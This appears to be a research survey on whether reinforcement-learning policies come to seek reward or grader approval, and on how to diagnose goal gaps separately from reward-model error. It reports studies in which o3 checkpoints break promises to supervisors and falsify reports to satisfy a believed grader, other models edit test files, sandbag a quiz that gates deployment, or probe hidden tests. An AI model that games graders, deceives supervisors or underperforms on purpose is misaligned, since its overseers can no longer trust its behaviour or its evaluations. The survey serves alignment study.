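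The prompts detected a strong preference when the researchers openly instructed a model to serve one party. However, they showed no growth in reward-seeking over the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the size of the effect depended on where in the prompt the note appeared. Højmark and colleagues attribute the missing growth to a failure of the method, partly because they expected growth and their other method found it. This argument is somewhat circular, so the other method needs supporting evidence from models whose preferences are already known.

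### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The other method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model further on invented documents that treat some claim as an established fact. The model absorbs the claim much as it absorbed facts in pretraining, and the test prompt doesn't need to mention it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a description of a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer the longer for-loop.
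2. Have a language model expand each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. They describe what the party wants and never show an AI system acting on it, because the trained model might simply imitate that system.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

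An early version of the experiment failed because it described only one party's preference. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favored comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too. Giving the grader and another party conflicting preferences blocks this inference.

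Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the opposing party, $f$ a style and $\neg f$ its opposite. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of style $f$ in the copy that believes the grader wants $f$ and the other party doesn't, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. One that always follows the other party has a gap of −100, and one with a fixed habit has a gap of zero. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers mostly report the difference in log-odds instead:

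$$\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where $R_1$ is the first rate in the formula above and $R_2$ is the second.

The experiment used three styles that don't affect whether the code is correct, so that the model had little reason to prefer one on its merits. Opposition to the grader came from users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control, since a coding model has little reason to care about it.

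### Checks on models with known preferences

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the party each model was trained to please. The grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points when the grader's preference conflicted with the users'.

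On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that the user-pleasing model had learned its new preference least well. It had still moved towards users compared with the original. The gap therefore seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whether a single model favours users or the grader.

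A further check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the version based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the version based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. This matched Redwood's impression that the gpt-oss-120b version had learned to reward hack more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

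These two models learned from rewards that paid for cheating. They show that flawed rewards can increase reward-seeking, but not that accurate ones do.

### o3 during its training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. All four came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, every style and both directions.

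Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When neither party was the grader, for example when users disagreed with the leadership, the gap between the two parties changed comparatively little, so a general increase in obedience to documents is an unlikely explanation. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and inconsistent on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

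Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming job, but it can get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that insists on honesty, while the other set swapped these preferences.

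| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model can falsify figures in a regulatory report.

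The late checkpoint broke its promises 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents had not taught it to break them. It mostly kept its promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. The leadership's wishes would presumably have had more influence on a less reward-seeking model.

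In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that the grader runs tests that will fail if it stays honest, so it should make the promise and break it. The researchers chose this transcript because it is striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this explicitly.

On the coding tasks, the checkpoints' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned any party's preferences except the grader's. This complicates the result, because a model that recalls only one side of a conflict has not really chosen between the two. Højmark and colleagues found similarly lopsided recall in the models with known preferences, and they attribute it to the preference itself, since a model trained to please someone tends to think about what that party wants. They also found that other explanations, such as longer reasoning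 or better absorption of the documents, did not account for the growth in o3's gap.

The results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the rates at the end of training varied by only four points, but the five document sets overlapped heavily. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that the public version of o3 received.

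The main limitation for the argument about accurate reward models is that nobody has shown the rewards in this run were always right. If they contained errors, a policy that anticipated the grader could have received more reward than an honest one, as we would expect from Christiano's argument. However, in a related OpenAI study of this run, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya found very little successful reward hacking in the training environments, so exploiting the grader's errors is probably not the whole explanation.

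### What models write about graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied metagaming, their term for a model reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model writing a compliance log might wonder whether a program will search its answer for keywords. Metagaming became more common over the o3 run, in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. It also rose on a task where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

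Later safety training had mixed effects. The OpenAI researchers compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 on several tasks:

| Task | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible programming job | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

On the log task, the misbehaviour rate also fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down the old ones. On the quiz, the model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples after safety training, up from 1.7% before.

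Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, reason about graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany its model releases, describe early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculating about what a grader would check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of that model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal representations that distinguished environments by how easy they were to exploit. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a task's hidden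 tests.

People disagree about whether this kind of reasoning reveals a motive. To do a job well, any system has to work out what its instructions mean and what counts as success. A model sees only text, which may not make clear whether the author considers the marking scheme part of the task. Reasoning about what the grader checks may therefore be an ordinary way to work out what the author wants. On this reading, when a refund assistant reasons that "the grader will want the current rule", "grader" means a careful reader.

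Some behaviour is harder to explain this way. In one test, a user asks for an odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned about the conflict and answered 4. Someone could still argue that the model took the block as a correction to the request.

The OpenAI researchers call metagaming broadly useful and not harmful in itself, and they say that the model's written reasoning did not directly show why it misbehaved. Metagaming and reward-seeking can also occur separately. A model may think about its grader at length and then ignore it, or adapt to the grader without mentioning it.

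The paired-document experiments are therefore better evidence of reward-seeking, because they measure what the model does when its beliefs change. They do not fully settle the dispute either, because a model could take the grader's preference as the best available clue to what its task is. That reading is strained, however, when the same documents describe its developers as wanting the opposite.

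### Turner's reply

Reports of models cheating on tests led many people to ask Turner whether he had been wrong to argue in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to do what earns reward, such as writing the expected test results into its code. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, while his 2022 claim was about reward optimization.

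Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, but Turner acknowledges that reward optimization also includes choosing an action because it maximizes reward, without any tampering. The experiment did not test for that.

Turner has nevertheless become less confident than he was in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins. They have also been trained on many stories in which clever AI systems are obsessed with reward, and may come to imitate those systems. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself and that, given a clear choice between getting reward and finishing the task,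 chooses reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

The o3 results do not meet that standard, since the checkpoints were not trying to alter their scores. When the late checkpoint broke its promise, it both finished the task and satisfied the grader it believed it had. The reverse condition comes closer to meeting the standard, because the model usually left the programming job undone when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But keeping a promise could also be a goal in its own right, and the documents had drawn attention to honesty.

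Turner and Højmark et al. can therefore both be right. A policy may adapt to what it expects a grader to reward without caring about the number in the training software.

### Other things a policy might seek

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen argues that the case for expecting reward-seekers applies equally to several similar goals. Reward-seekers belong to a broader family in his behavioural selection model, fitness-seekers, which seek different parts of the process by which training selects behaviour.

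One kind wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another wants a high return on its current action. The return at step $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models, the two goals lead to the same actions. With several rewards they can differ, because a return-seeker ignores rewards for earlier steps. A third kind of policy seeks influence in deployment. In the refund shop, it would try to remain the shop's assistant, even if that meant a lower score today.

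Developers might distinguish some of these goals with what Mallen calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the model control of its own reward in a sealed environment and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A policy that cares only about the current episode should accept, even if this leads the developers to discard it. A policy that wants influence in deployment should refuse, as a well-behaved one would.

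The test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers train against models that accept, they may just teach the next model to distrust such offers. Mallen worries more that repeatedly removing the policies that reveal themselves will leave those that hide that they seek influence.

He deliberately idealized his cases and expects real motives to be mixed. No experiment has yet shown how often training produces each kind. The distinctions still matter for interpreting the o3 results, because the grader gap does not show whether a model pursues a high score for its own sake or to survive training.

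### An approval-seeker without a grader

Redwood Research also considers what reward-seekers do when no reward is available. Some might act as if they were still in training, no matter how strong the evidence that they are not. Others might give the grader less weight as they become more confident that nobody is grading, so that their other motives determine their behavior.

The refund assistant shows what is at stake. Let $q$ be the weight it gives to being graded on question $x$, $\hat r(x,y)$ the score it predicts for answer $y$, and $d(x,y)$ the pull of everything else it cares about. It gives the answer that makes

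$$q\,\hat r(x,y) + d(x,y)$$

as large as possible. Suppose it predicts scores correctly, 1 for the new rule and 0 for the old one, but also has a mild preference for short answers. Quoting the old rule is quicker than explaining the change, which adds 0.1 to the old rule's total. The new rule wins whenever $q$ is above 0.1. In training, $q$ is close to 1, so the preference for short answers has no visible effect. If the assistant later puts only a 5% chance on being graded and weights approval accordingly, it quotes the old rule. An assistant that always acts as if it were in training keeps $q$ at 1 and states the new rule.

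Even that assistant can give the wrong answer if its predictions are wrong. Suppose it comes to believe that the shop now grades answers by customer satisfaction, and that customers prefer the old, more generous rule. It might predict a score of 0.9 for the old rule and 0.4 for the new one, and so give the old one. The accurate reward model would still score that answer 0, but the assistant is acting on its own prediction, $\hat r$.

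If the o3 results hold up, they refute the claim that reward can never become a trained policy's aim, but the argument about accurate reward models does not depend on that claim. A reward-seeker pursues the approval of whatever grader it believes is present. Its behavior matches what the reward model scores highly only while that belief is right and the prospect of being graded outweighs its other motives. Seeking approval is therefore another goal that earns full reward in training and can later diverge from the intended one.

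An assistant that seeks the grader's approval may still serve the shop's customers better than one that follows the manual, provided the shop keeps an accurate grader running and the assistant knows it. But a shop that scores every live answer could use the scores to choose among candidate answers, without relying on the assistant's wish for approval.

Reward-seeking is also harder to detect than the manual habit. A few questions about outdated entries would expose a policy with that habit, but a policy that seeks approval would answer them correctly if it recognised them as a test, because a test also has a grader.

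## Comparing the reward model with the policy outside the training distribution

When a refund assistant gives a wrong answer about an outdated manual entry, it may have learned to follow the manual, but the error could have other causes. The assistant might be unable to work out the new rule, or its answers might vary so much that it is often wrong by chance. It is also possible that the answer was correct but scored as wrong. Each of these problems needs a different fix, so the cause is worth identifying.

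### Three measurements

Take a set of prompts unlike those in training, such as questions about entries that a notice has overturned. Three numbers help to explain a low score on them:

1. the reward model's average score for the policy's ordinary replies;
2. its average score for the best of $n$ replies from the same policy, where the reward model does the choosing;
3. the share of pairs of the policy's replies on which the reward model prefers the same reply as careful human judges, meaning people with the manual, the notices and enough time.

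The following results are invented. Scores run from 0 to 1, and $n$ is 4.

| Assistant | Ordinary replies | Best of 4 | Agreement with judges | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.85 | 95% | It can write good answers but usually gives others |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.42 | 95% | It lacks the ability, or never found the good answer |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.85 | 60% | The reward model may be wrong |

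The first assistant's results are consistent with a goal gap, in which the policy pursues something other than what an accurate reward model rewards. Its candidates include good answers, and the reward model identifies them. Choosing among four replies hardly helps the second assistant, because its candidates lack good answers. For the third, neither score means much, because the reward model agrees with the judges little more often than the 50% expected by chance.

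A goal gap can also produce the second assistant's numbers. Suppose 60% of the test questions concern outdated entries, and an assistant gives the manual's answer to those 99.2% of the time. It scores 0.40 on ordinary replies and 0.42 with best-of-4. A policy that pursues a proxy more thoroughly writes fewer good candidates, so it looks less capable. To check whether the assistant is capable, the shop could ask it which entries the notices have changed, or see whether brief tuning on a few examples fixes its answers. Shah and colleagues treat the second result as a sign of capability.

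The first assistant's numbers can also be misleading, because best-of-n selects replies that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. Suppose an assistant gives only false answers, and the reward model wrongly scores 5% of them as 1 and the rest as 0. Ordinary replies then average 0.05 and the best of 16 average 0.56, though all of them are false. The judges should therefore read the winning replies as well as ordinary pairs.

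### Noise and a consistent lean

A policy whose mistakes are random, rather than explained by a proxy goal, also gains from best-of-n, because several tries are more likely than one to include a good reply. Imagine an assistant that answers every question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among six wrong answers. It scores 0.40 on ordinary replies and 0.87 with best-of-4, almost the same as the first assistant.

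The wrong answers themselves are what distinguish the two. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into a consistent part (bias) and a random part (variance). One version of their method uses squared error. Let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the true answer and a 0 for every other, let $f$ be the same kind of list for the answer the model gave, and let $\bar f$ be the average of $f$ over many samples. Then

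$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

For three invented assistants answering a question about an outdated entry, the formula gives:

| Answers to the question | Best of 4 | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 40%, six wrong answers 10% each | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 65% |
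| True 40%, manual's answer 60% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| True 1%, manual's answer 99% | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 1% |

The top two assistants have identical scores with and without best-of-4, but the one that leans towards the manual has much more bias.

Across the frontier models and tasks that Hägele and colleagues measured, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They expect failures of very capable systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But most of their tasks were exam questions and programming jobs, and none was designed to make a proxy diverge from the intended goal. Variance's share of the error can also rise when a model stops making consistent mistakes, even if its random mistakes don't increase.

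In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious right answers and sampled 20 replies to each from a range of models. Another language model then grouped the replies into positions, treating two positions as different if no single speaker could sincerely hold both. Replies from frontier models fell into 1.06 positions per question on average. Models with narrow extra training were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 described itself in compatible ways all 20 times, whereas a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Researchers often use such versions as stand-ins for AI systems with bad goals, but counting bad answers cannot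 show whether a single goal produced them.

A mixture of goals can also look like noise. If a policy trained to answer refund questions tells the truth 30% of the time and follows the manual 70% of the time, its answers to the same question will vary, even though each one fits one of two fixed patterns.

Bias on a single question still does not establish a goal, because an assistant may state the wrong deadline for one product every time after misreading one notice. Mistakes are evidence of a goal gap only if the same proxy predicts them across many different questions, including some where the manual is too generous and others where it is too strict. If "follow the manual" predicts both kinds of mistake, it explains them better than "please the customer", which predicts only the overly generous ones. The pairwise preference tests on maze agents use the same logic. A policy that follows its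 beliefs about the grader would answer all these questions correctly whenever it expected accurate grading, so detecting that goal requires something like paired belief training.

### How often reward models misjudge a policy's replies

The third measurement has a discouraging precedent. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained reward models and policies from LLaMA2-7B, a small language model of the time, to answer questions from the StackExchange websites. Two of the policies replied to 1,000 prompts, and human annotators chose the better reply in each pair without knowing which policy wrote it. The best reward model's scores disagreed with the annotators' choices on about 40% of the pairs according to the paper's detailed results, or 35% according to its summary.

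That reward model had done well on standard tests of human preference. It could tell good reference answers from worse ones on the same prompts, but it struggled with the replies that policies wrote. When Lu and colleagues removed the prompts that led to disagreement, reinforcement learning produced better policies.

These numbers put the system in the third row of the invented table, and they came from ordinary training prompts, before any shift. They are evidence of reward model error but don't show what goals the policies have. Some of the mismatch may also reflect disagreement among people. If two careful judges agree on only 75% of pairs, nobody can expect a reward model to agree with either of them on 95%, so the shop should first measure how often careful judges agree.

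*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, makes it easier to see where such errors come from. Its setup separates two distributions over prompts $x$ and replies $y$:

$$D_{\text{train}}(x,y) = \rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad D_\theta(x,y) = \rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The reward model learns from an early policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s replies to the prompts that people labelled, but it has to score the current policy's replies to other prompts. The change of policy or the change of prompts can each take it outside its training distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that more labels from the old distribution may not help. If the network cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the old replies generally differs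 from the best fit to the new ones, so RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

The prompts change again after launch. If people checked a reward model on last year's prompts and answers from last year's policy, they need to check it again on the new prompts and answers from the new policy.

### Looking for the feedback inside a policy

Researchers can look inside a policy for what it learned from its reward, instead of comparing scores from outside. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, did this with probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. In one task, they rewarded three small language models for writing positive text, using a published list that rates words from −4 to +4. They then trained probes to estimate the rating implicit in a model's activity when it read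 a word, and compared these estimates with the list's ratings.

The estimates had the right sign for 76% to 92% of words, depending on the model and on whether the words were positive or negative. But they captured almost none of the finer ranking: Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.02 and 0.09. For "precious", which the list rates 2.7, one probe predicted −0.81. The errors were larger for words the model seldom wrote, as expected if a policy learns little about replies it rarely generates.

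On two other tasks, where the probes only had to separate favoured from disfavoured text, they were right at least 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a language model may well distinguish toxic from harmless text before preference training, and a probe can find information that the model doesn't use to generate text. Marks and colleagues did test whether the models used such information in the positive-text task, by deleting internal features that seemed related to the task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model, from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third.

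A low tau is also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned a cruder goal than the word list, or it may have learned a finer goal that a simple probe failed to detect.

### The reward model implied by a policy

Some policies come with a reward model of their own. Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

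The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when two replies are compared. Any policy $\pi$ therefore defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

The goal gap can remain under DPO, even though the policy and the reward model are the same network. The implicit reward measures how much training raised the probability of a reply, while behaviour depends on the resulting probability. Suppose training raises the probability of the true answer to some question from 1% to 4% and lowers that of the manual's answer from 99% to 96%. The implicit rewards are $1.39\beta$ and $-0.03\beta$, so the implicit reward model correctly prefers the true answer, but the policy still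 gives the manual's answer 96% of the time.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that an implicit reward model can score every correct reply at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if training has multiplied the probability of a correct reply by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If correct replies start out at one in a million, they can stay extremely rare. The researchers also trained a model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but the model never produced a valid route.

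The same paper comes close to a direct comparison of judging and acting under one shift. Razin and colleagues trained pairs of reward models from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The explicit one had the usual extra layer that outputs a score, and the other was implicit. After training on general chat, their average accuracies were:

| Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
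|---|---|---|
| New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same kind of chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit reward models handled rewording better, while the implicit ones handled a change of subject better. In a simpler experiment, where models learned to prefer agreement to disagreement, explicit reward models ranked reworded replies perfectly. Implicit ones ranked them almost exactly backwards, with about 2% accuracy. The paper attributes this to how training updates each model. An explicit reward model learns mainly through its internal representation of a reply's meaning, whereas an update that makes one wording more probable in an implicit model can make another wording with the same meaning less probable.

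When trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, both kinds fell from 97% accuracy to just over 50%, hardly better than guessing. High accuracy in the domain where developers test a reward model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be useful in other domains.

These results do not settle how an explicit reward model compares with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on that model's scores. Researchers calculate the implicit reward from the probabilities of two networks, and the policy need not use that reward to produce an answer. But the results do show that small differences in how a network uses the same training data can change what it gets right after the distribution shifts, and that neither design is always more accurate.

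### Inferring a policy's goal from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior. Researchers could in principle estimate the "reward-result gap" that Leike and colleagues defined by applying this method to a trained policy and comparing the inferred reward function with the reward model.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, inferred reward functions from two small language models that they had trained to avoid toxic text. For each model, they paired non-toxic outputs from the trained version with toxic outputs from the untrained one, and fitted a reward function that scored the non-toxic outputs higher. The inferred functions classified new sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. New policies trained on the better inferred rewards were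 about as non-toxic as those trained on the original reward.

However, the researchers had chosen the pairs by toxicity, so the method tested for a property they had specified in advance. It would not have revealed whether the policy had learned an unexpected proxy, such as avoiding the subjects that toxic comments tend to be about.

A contrastive method from 2026, *IR³*, doesn't need sorted pairs. For each prompt, it mixes one reply from the trained policy with several from the policy before training, and trains a separate network $R$ to pick out the trained policy's reply. If the trained policy is a reweighted version of the earlier one, the chance that reply $y_i$ is the odd one out is

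$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}},$$

because the earlier policy's probabilities cancel. The network that results can score any reply to any prompt.

Both methods face the problem that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers regard this variety as useful because each version could reflect a different human preference. But someone looking for a goal gap still can't tell which of the two refund goals the refund assistant has, because its behaviour before launch fits both.

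Testing the assistant on questions where the goals conflict would distinguish between them. A reward function fitted to the assistant's earlier behaviour can't replace this test, because the fitted network may generalize differently from the assistant. For example, it might keep rewarding true answers after the assistant has started quoting old rules.

### Is judging easier than producing?

The first assistant's pattern, in which good candidates exist but the policy seldom chooses them, would be common if judgment generally held up better than behaviour under a distribution shift. This is plausible, since people can often recognize a good proof or sentence that they could not have written, and checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one.

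In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea. They trained evaluators to judge solutions to the three easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, then used them on problems from all five levels. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the test problems when 1,024 candidate solutions were re-ranked by an evaluator given human judgments only on easy problems. A majority vote among 256 solutions reached 46% at best. The evaluators evidently remained useful on harder problems, but so did the models that wrote the solutions. When they gave a single answer, models trained only on easy problems came within about three percentage points of those trained on all levels. The experiment therefore gives limited support to the idea that judging solutions generalizes better than producing them.

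Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using only plain statements. At intervals, they asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right. Every model could check the facts earlier in training than it could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

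The result reversed when a fact changed. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to give a different cure, and the models soon named the new one. When asked to judge answers, however, they accepted both the new cure and the old one. Nothing in the training sentences indicated that the old answer was now false. Similarly, in the refund shop, a reward model that had only read the notices might approve both the old rule and the new one, even after the assistant had learned to state the new one. Comparisons in which a judge rejects the old rule should help, but someone has to know that the rule has changed and collect them.

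Other evidence suggests that checking an answer can be nearly as hard as producing one. On two hard question sets, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models judged answers about as accurately as they generated them, though smaller models were worse at judging. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that studies have repeatedly found checking easier, but it cites one in which language models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at recognizing which ones were correct.

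The three measurements would also be harder to interpret if judging an answer were easier than producing one. On difficult mathematics, scores of 0.40 and 0.85 may mean only that right answers are hard to find and easy to recognize, in which case the policy is already answering as well as it can. The refund questions avoid this problem because giving the true answer and checking it both require reading the same entry and notice. On tasks like these, a large gain from best-of-n, combined with a consistent lean towards the manual, is better evidence of a goal gap.

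### Where the reward model is hardest to check

This comparison depends on the reward model still being correct outside the training distribution. People have to check that in new situations, where checking is hardest and judges have the least experience. A clerk can compare a refund answer with the latest notice in a minute, but judging a long proof or a large change to a program may take an expert days, and two experts may disagree.

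Careless reviewers can even reverse the diagnosis. Suppose the shop's reviewers check answers against the manual without knowing that some entries are out of date, and so prefer answers that follow the old rule. An accurate reward model will score every such answer lower than one that follows the current rule, so the shop will conclude that the reward model is faulty and the assistant is fine. If the reward model made the same mistake as the reviewers, the shop would judge it accurate.

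Even careful checking can miss errors. If judges examine the scores of 300 replies and find no mistake, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, with best-of-64 sampling, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the candidates for a given prompt is scored wrongly, and the reward model may then rank it highest.

The shop can make some of the checking easy by building test cases whose answers it already knows. It could copy the manual, change a few entries, and write notices that overturn them. Judges then know the right answers without research, and the reward model and the assistant face the same shift. Such tests cover only the changes someone thought of, and a policy that detects a test may behave better in it. The shop can also use complaints and failed refunds to find wrong answers. These labels are reliable and come from real situations, but they cover only the mistakes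 that come to light, and they arrive only after customers have acted on them.

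## Training on more varied environments

The refund assistant could learn to follow the manual because the manual was never wrong on a training question. The obvious remedy is to add questions on which it is wrong. The shop could put some outdated rules in the training manual, write notices that replace them, and have the reward model score the answers. Quoting an outdated rule would then earn 0, and the training updates would make the assistant less likely to do it.

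The remedy works only if the reward model is accurate on the added questions. A reward model that had learned "matches the manual" would give the old rule a 1 on those questions too.

### How much disagreement is enough?

Suppose a share $\Delta$ of the training questions concerns outdated entries. An assistant that tells the truth still averages 1, and one that follows the manual averages $1-\Delta$. In the mixture model with two sub-policies, the weight $w$ on truth-telling then grows at the rate

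$$\dot w = 2\Delta\, w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Solving for the time $T$ that it takes to get from weight $w_0$ to weight $w_1$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{1-w}-\frac{1}{w}+2\log\frac{w}{1-w}\right]_{w_0}^{w_1}.$$

Between 50% and 90% the bracket comes to 13.3, so $T$ is about $6.6/\Delta$. The units are arbitrary, but the ratios are informative:

| Share of questions on outdated entries | Average reward for following the manual | Time for truth-telling to go from 50% to 90% |
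|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 133 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 664 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 6,640 |
| 0 | 1 | never |

If the manual is wrong in 1% of cases, the correction takes a hundred times as long as it would if the manual were always wrong. The starting point also matters. If truth-telling starts with 1% of the weight, reaching 50% takes $54/\Delta$, about eight times as long as going from 50% to 90%.

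The policy also has few chances to learn from rare questions. If such questions made up 0.1% of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts, there would be 31 of them. A real network might need fewer corrections than the mixture model suggests, since an update on one outdated entry can change its answers about others.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

In the first experiments on this remedy, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the levels. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to run past the coin, and higher shares reduced it further.

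Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different kind of variation, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. In the tests, the agent collected coins wherever they were. It had never seen a coin in the first four fifths of a level, so training evidently doesn't have to cover every position.

Agents trained in mazes needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with cheese always in the top right corner, it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

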